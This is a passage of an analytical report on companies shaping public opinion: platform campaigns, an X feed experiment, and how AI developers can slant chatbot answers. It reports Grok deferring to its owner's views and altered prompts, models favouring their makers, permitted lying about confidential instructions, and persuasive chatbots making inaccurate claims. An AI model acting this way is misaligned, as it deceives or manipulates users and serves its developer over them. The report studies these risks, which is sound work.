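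Facebook sent its Indian users a notification asking them to send the regulator an automated email. The Next Web's *Facebook asks US and UK users to support Free Basics in India* (2015) reported that some people in Britain and the United States also got the request, which Facebook said was an accident. For the same campaign, the company paid for billboards and many two-page advertisements in national newspapers, according to Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's ‘Free Basics’ App* (2015). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared in a video and wrote a personal appeal in a leading newspaper.

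About 2.4 million comments arrived. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) sorts most of them by the route they took:

| Route | Comments | Content, according to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| supportfreebasics.in | more than 1,350,000 | identical template messages, with mobile numbers but no names or email addresses |
| facebookmail.com | about 544,000 | mostly support for Free Basics, without answers to the questions asked |
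| Save the Internet and similar forums | about 484,000 | also near-identical templates, but most answered the questions |

The first two routes brought in about 1.89 million comments by the regulator's count, nearly four times as many as the opponents' forums. Facebook claimed 11 million emails. The Wire's *What Facebook's Spat With TRAI Tells Us* compared the two figures and suggested that either Facebook was lying or one side had a technical fault.

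Some of the senders may not have agreed with the email the regulator received. SaveTheInternet's *If you've been misled by Facebook* listed users who had clicked only to read more but were recorded as supporters, and others who had written against Free Basics but appeared to their friends to have backed it. SaveTheInternet ran the opposing campaign, so its list is not a fair sample. But even if the button had misled no one, the emails would have shown very little about what people thought, since pressing it took a second and someone else had written the text.

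In a letter of 18 January 2016, which The Hindu quoted, an official at the regulator told Facebook that it was turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". Facebook answered that its users' support was "highly relevant". Three weeks later the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different content, except in emergencies. The ban ended Free Basics in India in its existing form.

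One of the regulator's reasons closely resembles Lindblom's argument. Most Indians were not yet online, and TRAI warned in its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) that if operators could decide which sites these people saw first, the selection would shape their "knowledge and outlook". It also doubted the promise that free users would move on to the full internet, because people who could not afford it before still couldn't.

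The campaign clearly failed to change policy, but its effect on public opinion is unknown. Many of those who pressed the button may already have supported free internet access, and anyone the campaign persuaded may have seen the billboards, newspaper ads and notification in the same week. Facebook could have tested the notification's effect by withholding it from a random tenth of its Indian users and later asking both groups what they thought. No newspaper advertiser could have done this as easily.

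Firstpost's *How Facebook lost the Free Basics battle before it even began* argues that Facebook's campaign was a blunder because it turned a regulatory question into a contest of public opinion, and the publicity helped supporters of net neutrality. This is plausible, but it is as hard to prove as the claim that the campaign worked.

Setting aside a company's template emails keeps the company from speaking for the public, but a regulator with that discretion can also dismiss real opposition as orchestrated. TRAI accepted that risk, and the opponents of Free Basics had used templates too. It judged comments by whether they addressed the questions it had asked. That was a sensible test because it favoured people who had thought about the issue without requiring them to agree with the regulator.

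### Uber and TikTok

Facebook had to persuade a regulator, but the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft could appeal directly to voters. In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 22, a measure to let app-based companies keep treating their drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. Before the vote, Uber showed riders a message in its app warning that prices and waiting times would rise if the measure failed, and riders had to tap to confirm it before they could order a car. Drivers received messages too, and some sued Uber, saying the company was pressuring them, but a judge declined to stop the messages before the election. The measure passed with about 59 percent of the vote.

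A ballot measure removes most of the doubt about whether policy follows opinion, because voters make the law themselves, but it doesn't separate the effect of the app messages from other influences on the vote. The companies backing the measure spent more than $200 million, roughly ten times what their opponents spent, and much of that paid for ordinary political advertising. The messages would have had to win over about 9 percent of voters to decide the result alone. That would be a larger effect than Alsan and Neberai estimated for extra exposure to the doctors' campaign, and a lot to expect from a few screens in an app. The messages could still have had a smaller effect.

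Riders also had their own reasons to vote yes. Someone who takes three rides a week would want to know if the price were about to rise, and a true warning would have helped her judge the measure. But she heard it from the company with the most to gain, at the moment she needed a ride, and the app did not show her the unions' reply. San Francisco, where Uber and Lyft have their headquarters, still voted against the measure.

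TikTok's attempt to rally its users against a bill in Congress failed. On 7 March 2024 the app showed American users a notice saying that Congress was planning a total ban. It urged them to call their representatives and gave them the number to dial if they entered a postcode. The bill actually required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Callers, many of them teenagers, overwhelmed congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0, the full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65, and it became law in April. Several members said the calls had confirmed their fear that a foreign-owned company could mobilise Americans for its own purposes. TikTok kept its American business at first because President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement in 2025.

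The flood of calls shows that a platform can get many people to act within hours. It is weak evidence that TikTok changed anyone's view, because people who use an app every day already want it. TikTok notified them that they might lose it and gave them an easy way to object. Unlike the American doctors, TikTok tried to get voters to lobby without first trying to change their opinions, and the politicians could see exactly where the calls came from.

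All three companies made their requests publicly, so opponents could answer them, and officials in India and Washington had a reason to discount the response. A company that wanted to protect itself more quietly would change which stories its users saw instead of sending them requests.

### The experiment on X's feed

Users cannot easily notice how a platform ranks its posts. The best causal evidence on whether ranking changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment published in Nature. The experiment ran in the summer of 2023 on X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before. At the time, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others from accounts they did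 not follow.

The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and recorded which feed each person was using. They then randomly assigned everyone to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. This gave the researchers two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

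The table shows how the people assigned to switch differed from those assigned to stay where they were, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
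| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It did not measurably change party loyalty or dislike of the other party. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to be sure.

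These effects are modest but not trivial for seven weeks of a slightly different feed. About 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25 percent of those who switched. If the feed's slant is taken to favor everyone holding that view, the shaping share *s* is about 0.07, the same as the low estimate for the doctors' campaign. Here, though, *s* measures the weight of the feed's slant, which may not have been the company's position.

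The researchers inferred that the effects persist, but did not survey people again months later to check. They reason that if the algorithm's influence wore off quickly, people who switched it off should have drifted back. On the combined index, these people moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, and not in the liberal direction. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal close to the size of the original shift, at least within seven weeks.

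The accounts people followed may explain the result. Those who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. Conservative accounts' share of those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. This may also be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, conducted with their owner, Meta, found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

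The two groups may also have been different kinds of people. Anyone on the chronological feed had deliberately rejected the default, and such people may react differently to a change in what they read. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

The experiment does not show that Musk intended any of this. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, so a system that promoted popular posts might have favoured conservative activists because they were good at attracting attention. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the platform introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. He endorsed Trump only in July 2024, about a year after the experiment.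 But an owner who discovers a slant he likes can leave it in place, and no experiment on users could detect that decision. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, as it might for Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company.

Lindblom's argument depends less on intent than on whether the slant protects the company, since he thought the circle could work through people who sincerely believed what they said. The survey questions concerned inflation, immigration, crime, Trump and Ukraine, and a user who came to think worse of Zelensky did not thereby become more lenient towards X. The experiment therefore shows that a platform's owner has a channel that can change opinions, but the change it measured was in general politics.

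A less noticed result may be closer to circularity. Posts from news organisations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed but only 11 percent of the algorithmic one. Journalists are among the people most likely to investigate a social network, so users who see fewer of their posts could learn less about the company that runs it. But the researchers did not count posts about X itself, and entertainment may have displaced news of every kind.

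The same design could test circularity directly. Researchers would ask participants whether the government should regulate social networks more strictly, and count how often each feed showed posts about that question. If as many people switched the algorithm on as in 2023, researchers could probably detect a 5-point shift in support for regulation, but not a shift of 1 or 2 points. A platform with tens of millions of users could run a far larger version without publishing the results.

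## Company documents and incidents: what AI developers can change in an answer

X's algorithm chose among posts other people had written, but a chatbot composes the whole answer, so its developer, the company that trained the model, can influence which facts appear, in what order and in what tone. Suppose a voter, Priya, asks a chatbot, "Should AI companies be liable for harm?" She may be about to write to her representative, and the developer would pay the damages if the law made it liable.

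Many people could ask a chatbot how to regulate AI companies. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) says hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in February 2026. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in six countries, 34 percent of people had used a generative AI system in the past week, 24 percent had used one to get information and 6 percent to get news. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classed about 29 percent of messages as requests for practical guidance and 24 percent as requests for information. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which 9.9 percent of people had consulted ChatGPT about health in the previous six months. None of these figures counts questions about regulating AI companies,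 which are presumably a tiny share.

### From the training data to the advertisement

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, and the developer decides what goes into it. If the collection contains many trade-association articles on how lawsuits slow innovation and few accounts by people who sued, the model will be trained more on the industry's arguments. This can happen without the developer intending it, because companies have been paying to publish their views for decades. Outsiders can see at most a summary of the collection.

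The developer then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training, on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage largely determines whether Priya gets a recommendation, a list of arguments or a refusal, and it is even harder to inspect. FitzGerald and colleagues explain that researchers without access to the code, training data or instructions can only question the product and compare its replies. In November 2024, FitzGerald's team asked seven chat systems scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories. The safeguards differed markedly between products, and seemed strongest on racist theories and on national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The team suspected that developers had been selective about where to put safeguards. That is a reasonable guess, but researchers cannot tell from replies alone whether the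 pattern was a deliberate policy or an accident of the training data.

Some developers also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Anyone can read these rules, but the public can't see how closely the training followed them.

A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Changing it can alter answers overnight, without new training. OpenAI used one to make ChatGPT's default personality more conversational on 22 January 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Priya usually cannot see the prompt, and asking the model about it may not help. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to refuse to reveal confidential instructions, and permits a lie as a last resort when a refusal would reveal that they exist. Anthropic and xAI publish prompts for their consumer chatbots, but readers have to trust that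 the published text is the one in use.

The company also decides which model replies and how long it works on the answer. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the thinking time of one ChatGPT model for users who had chosen the "extended" setting, and did not fully restore it until 4 February, more than three weeks later.

The chatbot may search the web to answer a question about current law. The developer chooses the search engine, how many pages the model reads and which sites to favour or exclude. Priya can follow the links in the answer, so this step is easier to check than training, but the answer doesn't show which pages were left out. Ownership can also affect what users see. Grok, from Musk's company xAI, was the only product in the conspiracy study to display posts from his network X beside its answers.

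Many chatbots also store facts about a user from earlier conversations. If Priya has mentioned that she runs a small software firm, her answer may focus on the cost of insurance. A neighbour whose son came to harm after talking to a chatbot may get an answer with more about victims. Both may find their answers helpful, and neither would notice a slant without comparing them. OpenAI forbids its models to produce political messages tailored to a particular person or group. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The approved reply offers general arguments, plus information that might interest him as a parent. The distinction is narrow, because selecting facts for him as a parent is already a mild form of tailoring.

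Advertising adds another commercial interest. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It promised to label the advertisements, separate them from the answers, keep them away from subjects such as politics and health, and not let them influence what the model writes. Anthropic said the same month that its chatbot Claude would stay free of advertisements. Priya can see an advertisement, but she can't see whether a wish to please advertisers affected the model's training. American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that regularly advertised in them, so a similar influence on chatbots is worth checking for.

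### The rules that developers publish

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected public statements on neutrality from seven developers. The table lists the main statements alongside what each company has published about its own interests.

| Developer | On neutrality | On its own interests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model must "never attempt to steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own" | Models may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal |
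| Anthropic | Claude should be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach" to political and social topics | "We don't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users" |
| xAI | Grok should be "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" | Since July 2025, a system prompt has told Grok not to take its views from Musk or xAI |
| DeepSeek | "The technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application" | Finke and Casper found nothing |
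| Meta | The company says it works to reduce political bias | Finke and Casper found nothing |
| Google | Guidelines for its Gemini app ask for balanced answers on contested political questions | Finke and Casper found nothing |

OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about steering. The company counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering, which covers most of what could go wrong in an answer to Priya. The quoted wording is from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document that December and again in August 2026, but its release notes list no change to the rule on agendas.

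One of the three goals in the same document's introduction could have the opposite effect. It is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm", and a model that acted on it would go easy on OpenAI. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the introduction is not a direct instruction to the model but should help to resolve ambiguities in the rules. The goal could therefore still affect whether an answer about liability mentions the lawsuits against OpenAI, because the rules are ambiguous on that question.

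OpenAI does give an example in which a user asks for a critique of the company for not releasing all its models openly. The model should write one, and replying that it cannot criticise its maker would break the rules. This is a good rule, but it covers the easy case, in which the user already knows what criticism to ask for. Priya asked a neutral question and would not know if the answer omitted something.

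Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also override the default of objectivity by instructing a model to argue one side of a political question. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. The company makes a stronger promise for ChatGPT itself, that it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity. Outsiders cannot check hidden messages against that promise, but it still has some value because a journalist or former employee who learned of a breach could hold the company to it.

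Even a balanced answer can continue the circle. OpenAI asks its models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Evidence is a sensible standard, but acceptance may be the result of earlier persuasion. If companies had already convinced most people that liability would ruin the industry, a model that followed this rule would give that view more space. In the earlier model's terms, the chatbot would pass the existing shaping share, *s*, on to the next user, though the developer would not be raising it. OpenAI recognises a similar problem with silence, and tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". This is close to what Lindblom feared on grand issues.

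Finke and Casper describe Anthropic's wording as weaker than OpenAI's and mostly about politics. This seems unfair, because the sentence about privileging Anthropic's interests, which they quote at the head of their paper, deals with the conflict directly. But Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. Anthropic holds that its interests deserve no special weight beyond this, so Claude should help with a critical story about Anthropic as readily as with one about anybody else. The distinction is coherent, because a chatbot that libels someone damages its developer in a different way from one that accurately reports a scandal. Still, a model has to learn the distinction from training, and one that learned it badly might treat any unwelcome fact about Anthropic as a harm to avoid.

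The other companies have published less to compare with their conduct. xAI's slogans do not settle what Grok should do when the truth is awkward for xAI. DeepSeek calls the technology neutral but also describes using algorithms and human reviewers to reduce the effect of bias on the model's values, which would be unnecessary if the technology were neutral. Finke and Casper found no statement on manipulation or conflicts of interest from Alibaba either. In their tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic favoured their makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of it, so neither good published rules nor their absence establishes whether a model is biased.

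OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match its rules. It usually writes the rules to describe behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months, and it admits that training can teach the wrong thing by accident. Staff from its legal, communications and global affairs teams comment on the rules alongside researchers. A company has legitimate reasons to want its lawyers to read such a document, but these teams also look after OpenAI's reputation and its dealings with governments, so they have an interest in what the model tells voters about AI law.

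### Grok's instructions in 2025

Three incidents at xAI show how some of these controls work in practice. In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its instructions found an instruction to ignore "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed that someone had changed the system prompt, as Finke and Casper note. He blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and said the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. This incident is the closest of the three to circularity, because the instruction hid criticism of the company's owner from people who had asked a question it was relevant to.

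On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk was born, into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. X users noticed at once, and the replies stopped within hours. The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor Grok around the clock.

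In July, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users saw in the model's displayed reasoning that it searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. Within a week, xAI explained that the model had identified itself as an xAI product and looked up what the company or Musk thought to agree with them. The company changed the prompt to require independent analysis.

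If that explanation is right, a model can come to defer to its owner without anyone ordering it to. That deference would not always favor the industry. In 2024 Musk publicly supported a California bill that would have let the state sue developers of the largest models over certain catastrophic harms. A Grok that consulted his posts might therefore have given Priya an answer in favor of strict rules, but her information would still have depended on one owner's opinions.

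xAI called the February and May changes unauthorised, but Musk has also intervened openly. Thompson and colleagues reported in The New York Times in September 2025 that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. This is good evidence that an owner can change a political answer within a day. It is not evidence that any reader changed her mind, and birth rates have little to do with whether governments should regulate xAI.

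The quick reversals offer limited reassurance because the problems were easy to notice. Grok answers many questions publicly on X, where thousands of people can see a strange reply, and its claims about South Africa were obviously out of place. A change in post-training that led a model to put the cost of lawsuits ahead of compensation for victims in its answers would attract no such attention, particularly in private conversations. The incidents that become public are therefore likely to be the clumsiest, as are the campaigns that historians can study.

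### Older channels and chatbots compared

The table compares chatbots with the channels that earlier companies used. Its entries are rough judgements, and they vary between countries.

| | Newspapers | Broadcasting | Search engines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one supplier | Usually one city or country | Usually one country | Billions of people for Google | Hundreds of millions a week for the largest |
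| Personalisation | Almost none in print | Almost none | Some, by place and past use | High, down to the choice of argument |
| Visibility of slant | Fairly high, except for omissions | Fairly high, except for omissions | Links visible, reasons for their order hidden | Low, because the user sees one finished answer |
| Independent suppliers | Many nationally, often one locally | Several | Very few | A few leading developers, plus open models |
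| Outside checking | Easy, from archives | Fairly easy, from recordings | Harder, because results vary | Hardest, because answers vary and models change |

Chatbots combine the reach of a search engine with the editorial control of a newspaper. Finke and Casper point out that people have different biases, whereas every copy of a model has the same ones. If a thousand journalists each dislike a different company, their biases will partly cancel out, but the biases in a thousand conversations with the same model will not.

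Chatbots also let users ask follow-up questions, an advantage the table leaves out. Priya can ask a chatbot for the strongest case against its first answer, or who would pay if the law changed, and she can keep asking. Mobil's newspaper readers could not do this. A curious user may therefore investigate an issue better with a slightly slanted chatbot than with a balanced article she cannot question, though an incurious user will probably stop after the first answer.

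### Whether people can still correct the companies

Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken the ways people keep institutions serving their interests. Some of these are deliberate, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others exist because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to produce and pass on its ideas. If AI systems take over much of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if nobody seizes power and no AI system rebels. The effects can also spread, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing laws and culture, and friendlier laws can then help them grow.

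Only part of this argument concerns circularity. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies might ignore voters even if no company had influenced their opinions. That would lower responsiveness, *r*, and it resembles Lindblom's privileged position of business. The cultural part of the argument is closer to circularity. If people form their views with help from AI systems, and those systems also write much of what other people read, a developer's choices could influence how the public judges that developer. Kulveit and his co-authors offer this as an account of how people could lose control, not as a measurement of how much they have already lost.

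One reply is that users can switch to a rival, compare answers and commission audits. OpenAI relies on a version of this argument when it gives business customers wide freedom to restrict their chatbots, trusting that those who go too far will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition does protect users against faults they can notice. Anyone can put Priya's question to four chatbots in a few minutes and notice if one never mentions victims.

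The reply is weaker when the fault is hard to see or every developer shares it. To detect favouritism, Finke and Casper had to put 206 negative news stories to 21 models in 25 different ways, which no ordinary user will do. Developers might also all prefer to avoid liability, in which case a user who switched would find the same slant elsewhere. But whether they do agree on liability, and whether that affects their models' answers, are empirical questions. Each developer's influence is also limited as long as Priya reads newspapers and talks to friends.

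Ghosh and colleagues suggest a multi-persona interface that would show several characters at once, each with a different perspective, so that the user has to weigh them instead of accepting a single reply. Priya might see an injured customer, an engineer and an insurer. This could well improve her inquiry, though the proposal needs testing with real users. The interface would be a poor safeguard against the developer, because the characters would typically run on the same model and could share its blind spots. Characters supplied by competing companies would be a better check.

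### Legal duties of neutrality and disclosure

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring a chatbot to be neutral about the company that made it. The closest American precedent is the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on political issues until the Federal Communications Commission abandoned it in 1987. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It applies only to government purchases and concerns political ideology, not favouritism towards a developer.

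AI developers have some disclosure duties. Under the EU's AI Act, they have had to publish a summary of the content used to train new general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 they have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. California has also required training data summaries since January 2026. These summaries can show that a developer used news articles or social media posts, but not how much weight the finished model's answers give to different arguments about liability. The EU also bans manipulative AI techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a slightly lopsided answer about tort law would be very unlikely to fall under the ban.

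Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek and Alibaba must by law take sides on some political questions.

The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest to a rule against companies favouring themselves. It bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. Finke and Casper describe a 2026 proposal in California modelled on the Act. Such a rule can stop a search engine from putting its owner's shopping service at the top of the page, but it does not cover how a chatbot describes a bill that would make its owner pay damages.

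## Controlled experiments: how far AI systems move opinions

A slanted answer protects a developer only if it changes what people think. Experiments can test this more cleanly than archives can, because researchers randomly assign who uses a slanted AI system. The size of the effect depends heavily on the AI's role, since people treat a writing aid differently from an opponent in an argument.

### Help with writing

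For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Its suggestions changed what people wrote, and a survey straight afterwards showed that the writers' own attitudes had also moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers thought this shift was probably short-lived and no larger than the shifts advertising ordinarily causes.

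Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". This may distinguish AI assistants from older channels such as Mobil's unsigned cartoons, because a person who accepts a suggested sentence makes the argument herself instead of receiving it from someone else.

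The same project led to *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Science Advances published in March 2026. In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about contested questions, and those with a biased assistant again moved towards its position. The questions included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

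Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That many people can decide a very close race, but the experiments did not measure votes. Someone who becomes a little less opposed to the death penalty after writing an essay may still vote the same way.

### Answers to questions

Priya, the voter who asked a chatbot about liability, wanted information, not help with writing. The experiment closest to her case is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), in which Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave each of 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They created the versions by adding hidden instructions to whatever the participant typed, and did not mention that a model might be biased.

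In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure subjects, asked the model about them, and then gave their opinion again. One subject was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. People tended to move in the direction of the model's bias, even when that bias conflicted with their party's usual views. On the subjects conservatives tend to favour, Democrats who used the conservative version of the model had about 2.7 times the odds of moving further to the right as Democrats who used the neutral one.

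In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided leftover city funds among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version took an average of 5.7 percentage points away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal version gave 5.0 points more to education and took 6.6 away from public safety.

In the opinion task, most people were only looking for facts. About 81 percent began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 percent ever asked for the model's opinion. In the budget task, the biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in emphasis. The conservative version, for instance, talked more about safety and veterans. This is close to the "selective emphasis" that OpenAI's rules forbid, and a slanted answer to Priya would probably look similar.

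On subjects that liberals favour, even the neutral version moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. An experiment can therefore show the effect of adding a slant to a particular AI model, but the comparison group's opinions are not the unshaped opinion of the earlier model.

Some people harden their views after talking to a chatbot slanted against them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss military spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts hardened their original position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases.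 These proportions are uncertain because 178 of the 514 recruits dropped out or did not finish the task, and people who disliked their chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

The two studies may differ because most Americans already have a view on military spending and few have one on covenant marriage. If so, AI liability is probably more like covenant marriage, because many voters have not thought about it and have no earlier position to defend.

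### Open argument

In the largest experiments, researchers instructed language models to argue for a particular position. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's assigned position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the models raised agreement by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was about 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

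The researchers also measured which choices made a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
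| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

Post-training made the largest difference. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, and OpenAI does not publish everything it changed between them. It may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, so a developer could increase its product's influence on every subject, including AI regulation, without intending to. But a developer's opponents could also use the technique in the second row, which made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

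The models changed opinions more by supplying a lot of information than by using knowledge about the user. That knowledge helped surprisingly little, although people who worry about chatbots often imagine them finding each person's weak spot.

Across all the experiments, the researchers' automated checks rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. The figure for the newer GPT-4o was 62 percent when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of all these choices would move people 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

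The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. In its published rules, xAI asks Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", but a model that never said anything false could still persuade people by giving them twenty true facts on one side and two on the other.

### The comparison with expert persuaders

A nine-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled person could move opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of people who argued for the same positions on ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

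| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The conditions were generous to the debaters. They chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, though their own results improved so little that the change could have been chance.

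The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The full-speed version made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong.

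This explanation makes the result less mysterious and perhaps less general. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI text, which also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in arguments they had prepared. The American doctors' campaign printed its arguments in advance, so it didn't depend on typing speed, but its pamphlets couldn't answer a patient's objections.

The AI also changed what people did. In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real but small, and a larger decision, such as a vote, may be much harder to influence.

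### How long the effects last

The researchers recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

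In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most, but not all, of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. The small remaining effect is some evidence that participants were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

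Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so nobody knows whether opinions that people form while looking up facts fade in the same way. They might last longer, because someone who has learned three drawbacks of a liability law and none of its benefits may remember the drawbacks long after forgetting where she read about them.

### Covert selling

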